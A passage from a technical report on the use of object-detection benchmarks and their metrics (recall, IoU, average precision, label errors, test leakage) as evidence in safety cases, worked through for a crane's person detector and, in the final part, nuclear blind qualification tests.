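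Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be high even for a model that detects nothing. Adelard's 2021 report for ONR gives the example of a model that looks for something present in 1 per cent of cases and scores 99 per cent by always answering "no". The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.84 for the yard network. A network with the precision and recall figures swapped would miss only 22 people and raise more false alarms, but it would also score 0.84. F2, a variant that treats recall as twice as important, gives the yard network 0.82 and the swapped one 0.87.

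All these figures depend on a threshold. The network gives each box a confidence value, and the developer sets the value below which the system ignores the box. With a lower threshold, the system finds more people but usually raises more false alarms, so a recall figure means little without the precision measured at the same threshold.

A scorer also needs a rule for when a box counts as right. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a worker's true box is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the network draws a box of the same size 10 pixels to one side, the boxes share 4,000 pixels and cover 6,000, which gives 0.67. If the network's box is 25 pixels to one side, the result is 0.33. A benchmark that requires 0.5 would count that as both a false alarm and a missed person, although the crane would probably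 have stopped.

The score also does not depend on the direction of the error. A box that is 10 pixels too close to the load makes the crane stop early, and one that is 10 pixels too far away makes it stop late, but both score 0.67. Adelard found that the measure penalises errors of position more than errors of size. A box 41 per cent too large in both dimensions scores about 0.5, as does a box of the right size shifted by 18 per cent in each dimension.

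### Average precision

Average precision removes the need to choose a threshold. The scorer ranks all the boxes by confidence and works down the list, recalculating precision and recall at each step. Take a test set with four people, for which the network draws five boxes:

| Box, most confident first | Contains a person? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
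| 2 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In its simplest form, average precision adds up the precision at each point where the network finds another person, counts zero for anyone it never finds, and divides by the number of people. Here that is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.69. COCO's headline figure is the average of this score over ten overlap requirements from 0.50 to 0.95 and all 80 kinds of object.

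The score stays at 0.69 whether the fourth person is sixty metres from the load or directly beneath it. It also summarises the detector's performance across all thresholds, although the crane will use only one. Adelard concluded that average precision is meant for comparing algorithms and gives limited information about how well any particular configuration performs.

### The MOT16 example and current scores

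A tracker can have good precision and recall even if its misses cluster on the same people, as they did for the pedestrian trackers in Adelard's 2021 report. Those trackers were scored on MOT16, a benchmark in which 759 people make 182,326 appearances over 5,919 frames of test video. The best tracker in Adelard's comparison missed 44,564 of those appearances and made 7,880 false detections, which gives a precision of 0.946 and a recall of 0.756. The benchmark's headline score adds together the misses, the false detections and the times the tracker confused one person with another, divides the total by the number of appearances, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 71 per cent.

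Yet the tracker followed 21.9 per cent of the people, about 166, for less than a fifth of their time in view, and only 46.9 per cent for more than four-fifths of it. Brief misses spread evenly over everyone could produce the same recall, and a crane that checks many frames a second might tolerate those misses.

Those figures describe trackers from 2021 or earlier, when the best detectors on COCO had an average recall of 0.70 with up to 100 boxes per image. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors, five of them newer. The best on COCO, Grounding DINO, reached an average recall of 0.705 with ten boxes per image, though the comparison is rough because the images differ. Its average precision over the ten overlap requirements was 56.9 per cent, which is the source of the crane supplier's figure. On a related score that also accounts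 for uncertainty about what an object is, Grounding DINO reached 79 per cent for large objects and 38 per cent for small ones. If the yard's cameras will see workers as small figures, the score for small objects is more useful than an average of the two.

### Errors in the answer key

Penquitt and colleagues also had crowdworkers re-annotate four object-detection data sets, including COCO and the street-scene sets KITTI and Cityscapes. Workers marked possible objects in three rounds, so that later workers could add what earlier ones had missed. Others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. The new labels cover 40 per cent more objects than the old ones on COCO, 60 per cent more on KITTI and 5 per cent more on Cityscapes.

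Some of the missing labels are not errors, because KITTI's original annotators deliberately marked some regions as "don't care" and COCO's sometimes labelled a group as one item. Most of the missing objects were small, hidden or crowded together. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose labels are at least 80 per cent likely to be right cuts the number missing from COCO's original labels from 16,219 to 2,685, which is still equal to about 7 per cent of the number of objects originally labelled.

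Detectors trained on the old labels scored lower on COCO once its labels were corrected. Grounding DINO fell from 56.9 to 52.1 per cent, and another detector, RT-DETR-L, from 52.4 to 47.2. On KITTI, RT-DETR-L fell from 78.5 to 27.3, while Grounding DINO, which nobody had tuned to KITTI's labels, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues' description of the rankings as largely stable fits COCO, where only close neighbours swapped places, but on KITTI the detector ranked fourth under the old labels moved to first.

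The KITTI result matters most for a safety case. If the people who labelled the yard's images skipped workers near the far fence, the network would learn to ignore those workers, and the test would count this as correct.

Correcting labels has changed rankings elsewhere. POPE, a benchmark that uses COCO images to test whether a model reports objects that are not there, inherited COCO's labelling errors. *RePOPE* (2025) found that correcting these errors substantially changed the order of the models. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) corrected the outlines of COCO's objects and retested fifty detectors. Detectors that drew sharper outlines gained, because the original labels had wrongly penalised them.

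### Test data that leak into training

A test measures how a model handles new cases only if those cases were not in its training data. Ramos and colleagues searched seven popular image data sets for test images with exact or near copies in training data, and found some in every set. About 4.6 per cent of COCO's test images had such copies in LAION, a collection of some 400 million web images that developers use to train large models.

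Leaked test images, which also appear in a model's training data, can have a modest effect on its overall score. A model trained on LAION correctly classified 67.7 per cent of the leaked images in ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, and 53.5 per cent of the others, but the leaked images were so few that they raised the overall score by only about 0.6 points. Leaks can also lower a score. When the same photograph had different labels in ImageNet's training and validation sets, two standard networks classified only about 30 per cent of the validation copies correctly, apparently because they had memorised the training label.

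Leakage can be far worse when the test data show places that the model saw in training. Some driving software uses camera images to map the lanes and kerbs around the car. The standard data set for testing it, nuScenes, comes from repeated drives around the same parts of Boston and Singapore. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) showed that about 85 per cent of the nuScenes test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. Re-dividing the data so that the test streets were new cut the average precision of the best camera-based model from 72.7 to 26.2 per cent. On Argoverse 2, a larger data set with less overlap, the same model fell from 65.3 to 55.2 per cent.

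One model trained on the original split correctly drew a side road that none of its cameras could see, evidently because it had learned the neighbourhood's layout in training. Training on four times as many frames raised the model's score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the new one.

The creators of nuScenes had split their data by time, which keeps the same parked car from appearing in both the training and test sets. This suits a test of car detection but not a test of mapping unfamiliar roads. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats leakage as a safety issue and covers separation by place as well as time. For the crane, the right split depends on the safety claim. A network that will only work in one yard may legitimately learn what its walls look like, so its developers can train and test it there, provided that the days and the workers differ.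 If the supplier wants to sell it to other sites, the test needs to include other sites.

### Tuning on the test set

Textbooks forbid using the test set to choose hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers fix before training, but many developers do it anyway. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the harm by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 versions of a network with random hyperparameters, picked the version with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, and compared the two on the test set.

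On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images, choosing a network version by its test score inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points. In nearly half the runs it made no difference, almost always because both methods picked the same version. On a language task with about 4,000 examples, the inflation was 1.0 to 1.6 points. On each of the five benchmarks, the same network ranked first under both methods.

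*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting, even though teams submitted repeatedly to the same leaderboard. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a proposal for estimating the risk of overfitting in a particular case, based on how much information it would take to explain the model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. The less information the referee needs, the less the test set can have shaped the model.

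These results are only partly reassuring, because Fregonara and colleagues tried 30 random settings at a time, and a developer who studies each result before choosing the next setting could inflate the score more. They also did not measure the inflation that builds up when many groups reuse one test set for years. Inflation also depends on how much feedback developers get. A leaderboard that reveals only a new best score gives them little information, but one that ranks systems on several criteria lets many more entries become "best" at something. Safety benchmarks should report results separately by distance and weather, but this gives developers more to tune against.

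Inflating a score by one point also matters more near the top of the scale. If tuning to the test set raised reported recall from 98 to 99 per cent without improving the system, the reported miss rate would be half the true one. A secret test set prevents this, but someone has to decide who keeps it.

### Fresh test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, and ran existing models on the new sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, nearly tripling its error rate.

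The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images, and the order of the models hardly changed. If years of tuning on the old images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, so Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder.

The replication itself caused part of the drop. The researchers had tried to match the new images to the old ones on selection frequency, a measure of quality based on human judgements. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured selection frequency again, corrected for a statistical bias in the matching, and found that only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop on ImageNet remained unexplained. Specialists following the original recipe had unintentionally made a noticeably harder test. A dutyholder who collects new yard images "in the same way as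 before" should therefore expect the score to move for reasons unrelated to the network. Changes of site or season will move it further, as hospitals have found with diagnostic software.

### Benchmarks that do not measure what they name

A benchmark can have perfect labels and a clean split and still test the wrong thing. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. In the largest recent check, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, and 53 per cent offered some evidence that the benchmark measured it. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27 per cent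 relied partly on data chosen because they were easy to obtain.

These percentages may not hold for object detection, where "find the person" is easier to define than "reasoning", but the underlying questions still apply. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes content validity, whether the tasks cover the subject, from predictive validity, whether scores support claims about later behaviour. A pedestrian benchmark filmed from pavements and cars has weak content validity for a camera pointing down from a crane's hook, since it contains few hard hats seen from above. Its predictive validity is unknown until someone compares scores with results in the yard.

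Adelard says that test data should represent the items of concern, and may contain them in different proportions from the training data. A test set for the crane can therefore include a much higher proportion of crouching workers than the yard does, so that the score for crouching workers rests on hundreds of cases. The dutyholder must then report that score separately, because the overall average no longer reflects performance on a normal day.

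### Image sets for landing aircraft, and damaged images

Some researchers have built benchmarks around a safety use from the start. *LARD* (2023) is an open data set for finding a runway in the view from an aircraft about to land. It first defines the approach cone, the region of positions from which a landing aircraft might see the runway, and then fills that region with images. Nearly all the images are synthetic, with only 103 real ones, because labelling real landing footage by hand was slow.

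Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *LARD 2.0* that parts of the first version's approach cone led to unrealistic landings, and that that version covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial traffic. The new version limits its operating domain to aircraft between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway threshold, within 3 degrees of the centreline, on a descent path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees and in ideal weather. Its roughly 110,000 images of 260 airports come from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. No airport appears in both the training and test images, which prevents the kind of leak that inflated the mapping software's scores.

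The researchers also labelled runways just outside the domain, with angles or distances up to twice the limits. They trained one version of a detector only on runways inside the domain and another version on both kinds. On runways inside the domain, the first version scored 0.697 and the second 0.627. When the same two networks were scored on both kinds of runway, the first scored 0.650 and the second 0.694. The first found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways just outside the limits, and the second found 7,808.

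Bougacha and colleagues therefore propose a third score that includes whichever of the outside runways give the detector the best result. This avoids penalising a detector for finding a real runway slightly too early, but it selects the runways after the detector has produced its results, so a regulator should ask for the two plain scores as well. The overlap requirement matters just as much. The first detector's 0.697 is an average over strict and lenient requirements, and with a requirement of 0.5 alone it scores 0.967. The second drew 100,504 boxes for 61,788 labelled runways, so at least 38,716 were false or duplicates, yet its score at that requirement was also 0.967. False boxes lower the score only slightly if nearly all of them have lower confidence than the correct ones.

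The most useful result for a safety case came from mixing the image sources. A detector trained only on images from one simulator, X-Plane, did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, while a detector trained on all five sources did best on average. This comparison shows how much performance depends on the image source, which a single-source benchmark cannot measure, and it gives a reason to doubt that success on synthetic images will carry over to a real camera. The data set has no fog, rain or night scenes, since some of its sources cannot simulate them. It also tests only runway detection, the first of three steps, and not the later steps of finding the runway's corners and calculating the aircraft's position.

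Robustness benchmarks fill part of the weather gap. Their makers take an existing test set and use software to add noise, blur, fog or snow at several strengths, keeping the original labels. The resulting curve shows how fast the score falls as conditions get worse, which helps a dutyholder decide where the operating domain should end. But artificial fog does not fully reproduce real fog, and ten altered copies of one photograph are not ten independent tests. Good results therefore justify a trial in real fog but do not replace one.

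### What benchmarks do well

In most of these experiments the absolute scores changed a lot while the systems' rankings barely changed. ImageNet's ranking held on new images, the mapping software's mostly held on new streets, and CIFAR-10's held despite tuning on the test set. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) records its authors' deep surprise that thousands of papers could reuse the same data with so little harm to the rankings. KITTI and POPE are the exceptions, and in both the answer key changed.

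This makes benchmarks well suited to choosing between suppliers. If three companies offer detectors for the crane, each can report figures from its own test images at its preferred threshold, and nobody can compare them. A common set of images and one scoring rule make the scores comparable. The buyer should still ask how much each score varies when the developer repeats the training. On the language task that Fregonara and colleagues used, the only two networks that swapped places differed by 0.3 points, while repeated runs of the same network typically varied by more than 1.3.

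Benchmarks are also quick to repeat. Each of LARD 2.0's image sources took 15 to 40 hours to produce its images, and labelling them then took minutes. Retraining resets the count of failure-free trials to zero, so a developer who retrains the crane's network every month cannot stage 2,995 approaches each time. But the developer can run a benchmark overnight to check whether the new version is worse at recognising crouching workers. If it is, the dutyholder can reject it before any trials with dummies.

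A low score is often more informative than a high one. A high score can come from test images that leaked into the training data, missing labels or an easy test set, and estimating the crane's failure rate from it requires further assumptions. But a detector that misses a third of the workers in clear, well-labelled images from the yard is very unlikely to do better in the rain.

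## Reading a benchmark result as evidence for a safety claim

Suppose the supplier of the crane's person detector has filmed 10,000 frames with a person in view, and the network misses the person in 50 of them, giving a recall of 99.5 per cent. The dutyholder wants to use this result in a claim about how often the crane will fail to stop for somebody. The figures are imaginary, but the conversion works the same way with real ones.

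The dutyholder has to start with the claim, because it determines which frames and errors count. Here the claim is that in dry weather, by day or night, with the load moving at less than half a metre a second, the camera misses a person walking into the load's path on at most one occasion in 1,000, a probability of failure on demand of at most 10⁻³. Frames filmed in rain therefore count neither for nor against the claim. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, takes the same approach. Its central claim is that a model satisfies defined safety requirements in a defined operating context, and evidence of good general performance does not establish this.

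The next step is to define a dangerous failure. If the camera takes ten frames a second, one missed frame is harmless because the network processes another a tenth of a second later. If the crane can still stop in time after two missed frames in a row but not after three, a dangerous failure is any approach in which the network misses the person in three consecutive frames. This definition is cautious, since three misses at the start of an approach still leave time to detect the person and stop.

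What counts as a failure depends on the equipment around the network. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), which studies how computer faults affect object detectors on driving data, treats a miss as persistent if it covers at least 10 of 15 frames. The 15-frame window is based on a critical reaction time of about half a second and a camera running at 30 frames a second. The same detector can therefore have a different failure rate on a faster crane or with a slower camera.

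### From frames to approaches

If misses were independent, the chance of missing three particular frames in a row would be 0.005³, or about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. An approach lasting 50 frames contains 48 runs of three, so the chance of a dangerous failure would be about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per approach, more than 150 times lower than the claim allows.

But the 10,000 frames come from only 200 approaches, and all 50 misses fall in two of them. The network missed one worker for 30 frames in a row and another for 20. Both approaches failed, so the estimated failure rate is 1 per cent per approach, over 1,600 times the figure that assumed independence. Recall would be the same however the 50 misses were grouped, but the number of failed approaches would not. If the misses had been isolated, no approach would have failed. If they had come in groups of three, they could have caused 16 approaches to fail, or 8 per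 cent.

Real detectors can miss the same object in several consecutive frames. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that a detector's success depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, so an error in one frame is likely to recur in the next. In an example from KITTI, a laser-based detector lost a car for three time steps before finding it again. The detector probably missed the car because it was distant and had black surfaces that absorbed the laser light. Tracking software that assumed independent misses, at 5 per cent each, would have cut its probability that the car existed from 0.999 to 0.11. Allowing for persistent misses, Motro and Ghosh calculated 0.875. A safety case that multiplies per-frame miss rates also wrongly assumes that misses are independent.

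Changing the unit also changes the sample size. With two failures in 200 approaches, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3.1 per cent. Even with no failures, it would be 1.5 per cent. The approaches may also be related, for example if the supplier filmed all the night ones during a single shift when a floodlight was broken.

### Reweighting to the conditions on site

Both failures happened at night, and the benchmark contains far fewer night approaches than the yard will see.

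| Light | Approaches tested | Dangerous failures | Failure rate | 95% upper limit | Share of real approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 180 | 0 | 0% | 1.7% | 60% |
| Night | 20 | 2 | 10% | 28% | 40% |

The dutyholder multiplies each failure rate by that condition's share of real approaches and adds the results, which gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 per cent = 4 per cent. The uncertainty also grows, because the night figure rests on 20 approaches. To be 95 per cent confident in the total, the dutyholder can take a 97.5 per cent upper limit for each condition. These limits are 2.0 per cent by day and 31.7 per cent by night, and the same weighting gives a total of about 14 per cent.

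Reweighting is most useful when testers have deliberately sought out difficult and rare cases, as Picardi and colleagues recommend. The dutyholder then needs a record of the conditions in each approach and an estimate of how common those conditions are on site. Shift logs could supply the share of night work. If that share could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent, the reweighted estimate ranges from 2 to 6 per cent, and the safety case should use the higher figure.

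Reweighting cannot supply results for conditions that nobody tested. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists six features that might affect a detector of road signs: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Each has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. A benchmark of 200 approaches to a sign would leave at least 1,528 combinations untested. An assessor who groups conditions must assume that the network behaves similarly within each group, and needs a reason to believe this.

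### Testing the 10⁻³ claim

The estimate of 4 per cent is 40 times the claimed rate. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the night failure rate were below 1.8 per cent, two or more failures in 20 approaches would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. Even if the system never failed by day, a night rate of 1.8 per cent would make the overall rate 0.7 per cent, seven times the claimed rate. Unless the labels are wrong or the night approaches were unrepresentative, the benchmark refutes the claim. An assessor can check both possibilities by watching two short recordings.

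The dutyholder could limit its claim to daylight. The 180 successful approaches support a limit of about 1.7 per cent, which is within ONR's Class 3 range but short of 10⁻². Reaching 10⁻³ would take 2,995 failure-free daytime approaches. Drawing the boundary after the failures are known also introduces selection bias. Any two failures have something in common, and if both workers had worn dark jackets, the dutyholder could have excluded dark jackets instead. It would therefore need a fresh set of daytime approaches to confirm the boundary.

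The benchmark may also support a very modest claim for the whole operating domain. The cautious limit of 14 per cent is below ONR's threshold of about 3 × 10⁻¹ for requiring a robust justification. A dutyholder could assume that the camera fails on three approaches in ten and rely on fences, slower lifting or exclusion times for the remaining protection.

### Weighting errors by consequence

Counting failed approaches gives every failure the same weight, so an empty hook brushing a hard hat counts as much as a two-tonne load striking a worker. The dutyholder can set a separate claim for each level of harm, with a stricter limit for the worst, and repeat the calculation for each. The speed of the load may then change both the severity of a failure and the number of missed frames the system can tolerate.

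Researchers on driverless cars have mostly tried to build the consequences into the score itself. In a model by Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, every object gets a weight between 0 and 1 based on its distance from the vehicle, how close it will come on its present course, and how soon. Each of the three factors equals 1 − (x ÷ limit)², or zero beyond the limit, where the user chooses the limit. The combined weight is:

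κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance) × (1 − κ_closest approach) × (1 − κ_time)

For the crane, suppose the limits are 10 metres, 5 metres and 10 seconds. A worker 3 metres from the load, due to pass within 1 metre of it in 2 seconds, scores 0.91, 0.96 and 0.96, so the combined weight is almost exactly 1. Someone 9 metres away and walking away from the load scores 0.19, 0 and 0, for a weight of 0.19. Missing the first person counts about five times as much against the detector as missing the second. Ceccarelli and Montecchi use these weights to calculate versions of recall, precision and average precision.

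They then ranked nine detectors on finding cars in nuScenes, first by ordinary average precision and then by the safety-weighted version under each of 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a detection had to lie within half a metre of the true position, the safety-weighted ranking differed from the ordinary one for 567 combinations. With a tolerance of 4 metres, it differed for 1,425. The detector with the best ordinary score often did not rank first in the safety-weighted ranking.

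The ranking changed mostly among detectors with nearly equal scores. With a tolerance of 2 metres, the two best had ordinary scores of 0.874 and 0.872. In one of the settings that changed the ranking most, their safety-weighted scores were 0.884 and 0.891, which reversed their order. The two camera-only detectors were far behind on both measures. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), which first appeared in 2020, reports a test of three detectors on KITTI in which the one with the best ordinary scores also had the best safety score, by a wider margin. A buyer should therefore calculate a safety-weighted score when two candidates are close, but has less reason to expect it to change the ranking of a detector that is far behind.

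More importantly, safety scores can expose rare, severe errors. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes another safety score for driving software, reports a case in which mean precision, recall and F1 were all above 0.95. But the safety score for detected objects averaged about 0.7 and fell as low as 0.02, because the detector sometimes missed highly critical objects. Even a weighted average can hide such misses, so the minimum score was more informative than the mean.

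The weights are judgements about importance, and Ceccarelli and Montecchi state that they are not probabilities. No formula turns a weighted recall of 0.95 into injuries per year. *Risk Ranked Recall* (Bansal, Singh and colleagues, 2021) avoids part of the problem by sorting objects into those on an imminent collision course, those that might collide and those that will not, and reporting recall for each group. A regulator can interpret recall for the imminent-collision group without accepting any weights, but must still convert it from a share of objects in frames into a rate per demand.

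### Placing the detector in its system

A detection prevents an injury only if the software acts on it and the brakes work, so the dutyholder must add the chance that these fail. Other protection can reduce the total, but only if it works when the camera does not. Suppose a driver also watches the load, and stops it in 90 per cent of the approaches that the camera misses by day and half of those it misses at night. Every recorded camera failure happened at night, when the driver fails half the time, so the 4 per cent failure rate falls to 2 per cent. Using the driver's average failure rate over all real approaches, 26 per cent, would give an estimate of about 1 per cent, which is too low. The same reasoning applies to an automatic monitor that catches missed detections.

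### Published chains from perception errors to crashes

Safety cases have often left out these intermediate steps. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Bloomfield and colleagues, includes two sample claims: that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its detector identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of images that contain them. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point out that nothing in the template connects the second to the first. Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception, supplies the connection and works it through for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometres an hour:

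1. Physical calculations and simulation showed that losing sight of the stopped car for 0.48 seconds at the worst moment could cause a crash. The detector processes ten frames a second, so this takes five frames.
2. The car's tracking software remembers an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during an approach of at most 55 frames.
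3. On KITTI frames with a car ahead, the detector missed it in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded ones. Salay and colleagues used the tops of the 99 per cent confidence intervals, 6.7 and 11.0 per cent.
4. Assuming independent misses, the chance of at least 14 in 55 frames is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones.
5. Weighting these by how common each kind of scene is gives about 10⁻⁴ per approach.

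The case study cautiously assumes that junctions are 500 metres apart and that there is a stopped car at every one. At that exposure, the resulting crash probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach allows one crash every 5,000 kilometres, or about 125 hours of driving at the speed limit. The case study does not set an acceptable level of risk.

Crowded scenes contribute 89 per cent of the risk, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them, because 67 frames are too few to rule out a high miss rate. The upper figure of 11.0 per cent also comes from a normal approximation, which is poor with only three misses. An exact binomial calculation gives about 15 per cent, and carrying that through the remaining steps raises the result from 10⁻⁴ to about 1.6 × 10⁻³. Testing a few hundred more crowded frames would probably strengthen this safety case more than improving the detector would.

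The independence assumption could matter even more. Salay and colleagues accept that it fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably go on missing it. If the detector always missed one stopped car in 1,000, the failure rate would be at least 10⁻³ per approach, whatever its average miss rate per frame. The template is most useful for the steps that do not depend on this assumption, those that establish which misses matter and how many it takes to cause harm. When developers retrain the detector, they need to recalculate only the miss rates and the figures derived from them.

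Paterson and colleagues convert in the opposite direction, from a tolerable risk to a requirement for the network. In their example, a car must obey stop signs. Engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and divide by the number of signs the car will meet. The camera's frame rate, the decision software and the braking distance then determine how often the network must see each sign. As a result, the network must correctly detect stop signs in 95 per cent of frames in which one lies within 80 metres. Another requirement limits false detections to 1 per cent of frames, because needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.

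The 95 per cent requirement has to apply to each sign, because a network that never detected one sign in twenty could still meet it as an average over all frames. Paterson and colleagues translate the requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must also hold across the listed ranges of weather, light and damage. They add that developers must justify this threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements. This is hard to show because mean average precision combines several kinds of error. According to *USC* (2022), surveys have found more than ten variants of the calculation. Keeping the 95 per cent requirement alongside the mean average precision would be safer than replacing it.

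The road-vehicle standard ISO/PAS 8800 also works from the vehicle's hazards towards the network. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what developers should draw on when writing safety requirements for an AI component, including the requirements allocated to it from the wider system, a definition of its input space, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. ISO/PAS 8800 complements ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but not well enough.

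*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under some conditions while a driver stands by to take over. Developers who follow the standard still have to work out how many misses cause a crash and how often the dangerous situation arises.

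### Whether benchmarks belong in a safety case

A regulator might prefer to exclude benchmarks altogether because so many steps separate a score from a safety claim. A precise figure such as 99.5 per cent can suggest a level of safety that the test does not justify. The US National Academies (2025) call for a shift away from focusing on the performance of machine-learning algorithms in isolation. *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, a 2023 report by the British regulators ONR and the Environment Agency, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes discussions with industry about two proposed uses of AI. The participants did not think they could make a numerical claim about an AI component at the time, and feared that reliability figures could encourage the wrong behaviour. Where the consequences of failure could be significant, the report advises assuming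 that the AI component fails every time.

This objection is strong against using a score as a failure rate but weaker against benchmarks in general, which have other uses in a safety case. For example, the crane benchmark refuted a 10⁻³ claim with 200 filmed approaches, before anyone had to walk towards a moving load.

When a dutyholder uses a benchmark to choose between designs, the comparison has to use the right unit, which here is the approach rather than the frame. Suppose a rival detector misses 100 of the same 10,000 frames, but never two in a row. Its recall is lower, at 99.0 per cent, but it has no dangerous approaches. This is a weak reason to prefer it. If the two detectors were equally good and exactly two approaches separated them, both would favour the rival one time in four by chance. Testing more night approaches would show which detector is better faster than testing more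 approaches of every kind.

ONR and the Environment Agency recommend considering a benchmark to indicate the performance of the whole system, "including the extremes of the operational envelope". For the crane, the supplier could film approaches at a series of light levels and find where dangerous failures begin. The dutyholder could then fit an ordinary light sensor that stops automatic lifting while the light is still well above that level. Using the benchmark this way does not require a failure rate for the network, and the resulting rule is easy to check. But recorded frames test only the detector. To measure the whole system at the edge of its operating domain, the dutyholder has to stage approaches with dummies near that light level and see whether the load stops.

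The map of safe conditions is also specific to one site. ONR and the Environment Agency advise operators to assume, when they move an AI system to a new use, that the existing training data are inadequate until somebody shows otherwise. The same caution applies to a benchmark.

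## Blind qualification tests and who holds the test data

Developers can download most public benchmarks, so test images easily end up in training data. Inspectors of nuclear reactors take blind tests, in which other people keep the answers secret. The inspectors look for cracks in welds and pipes by non-destructive testing, which examines a component without damaging it. The main method is ultrasonic testing, in which a probe sends high-frequency sound into the metal and records the echoes. Both cracks and the edges of a weld return echoes, and an analyst has to tell them apart.

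American rules once prescribed how to carry out an inspection. Experiments in the 1970s showed that the prescribed methods were less reliable than experts believed, and at the Nine Mile Point plant inspectors missed large cracks in piping that was already leaking. *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII*, a 2013 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cites research showing that no written procedure could describe precisely how to tell a crack from a harmless echo. The developers of the crane's camera have the same difficulty defining a person. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) responded in 1989 with Appendix VIII of its inspection code, under which inspectors, equipment and procedures are judged by their results on test pieces.

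### How a blind test works

1. The test organisation makes specimens, also called mockups, which are sections of pipe or vessel with flaws of known size and position.
2. It mixes flawed and unflawed sections and keeps the answer key secret.
3. The candidate inspects the specimens with the equipment and written procedure intended for the plant, and reports where the flaws are and how large.
4. An examiner compares the report with the key and counts the flaws found, the flaws missed and the false calls, which are reports of flaws that do not exist.
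5. The candidate passes by finding enough flaws without exceeding a limit on false calls.

Without a limit on false calls, a candidate could pass by reporting a flaw everywhere. Suppose a test has ten flawed and twenty unflawed sections, and the candidate must find at least eight flaws with no more than three false calls. An inspector who finds 90 per cent of flaws and raises false calls on 10 per cent of sound sections passes about 81 per cent of the time. Someone who tosses a coin for each section passes less than once in 10,000 attempts. Still, finding eight flaws out of ten is weak evidence of a high detection rate, because at 95 per cent confidence it shows only that the rate is at least about 49 per cent.

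American utilities chose the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organisation, to run these tests. The tests were hard even for experienced staff. EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008) reports that certified inspectors' first-attempt pass rate was rarely above 50 per cent, and that inspectors returning to renew one qualification passed 57 per cent of the time on average.

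### The 29-out-of-29 rule

To support a detection rate by testing alone, engineers often use the rule that 29 detections without a miss support a claim of at least 90 per cent detection at 95 per cent confidence. The rule follows from the formula for failure-free trials. A system that finds 90 per cent of flaws will find 29 independent flaws in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. With 28 flaws the probability is 0.052, just above the 0.05 limit.

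Like any failure-free test, this one fails many good systems, so testers can plan a longer one that allows for misses.

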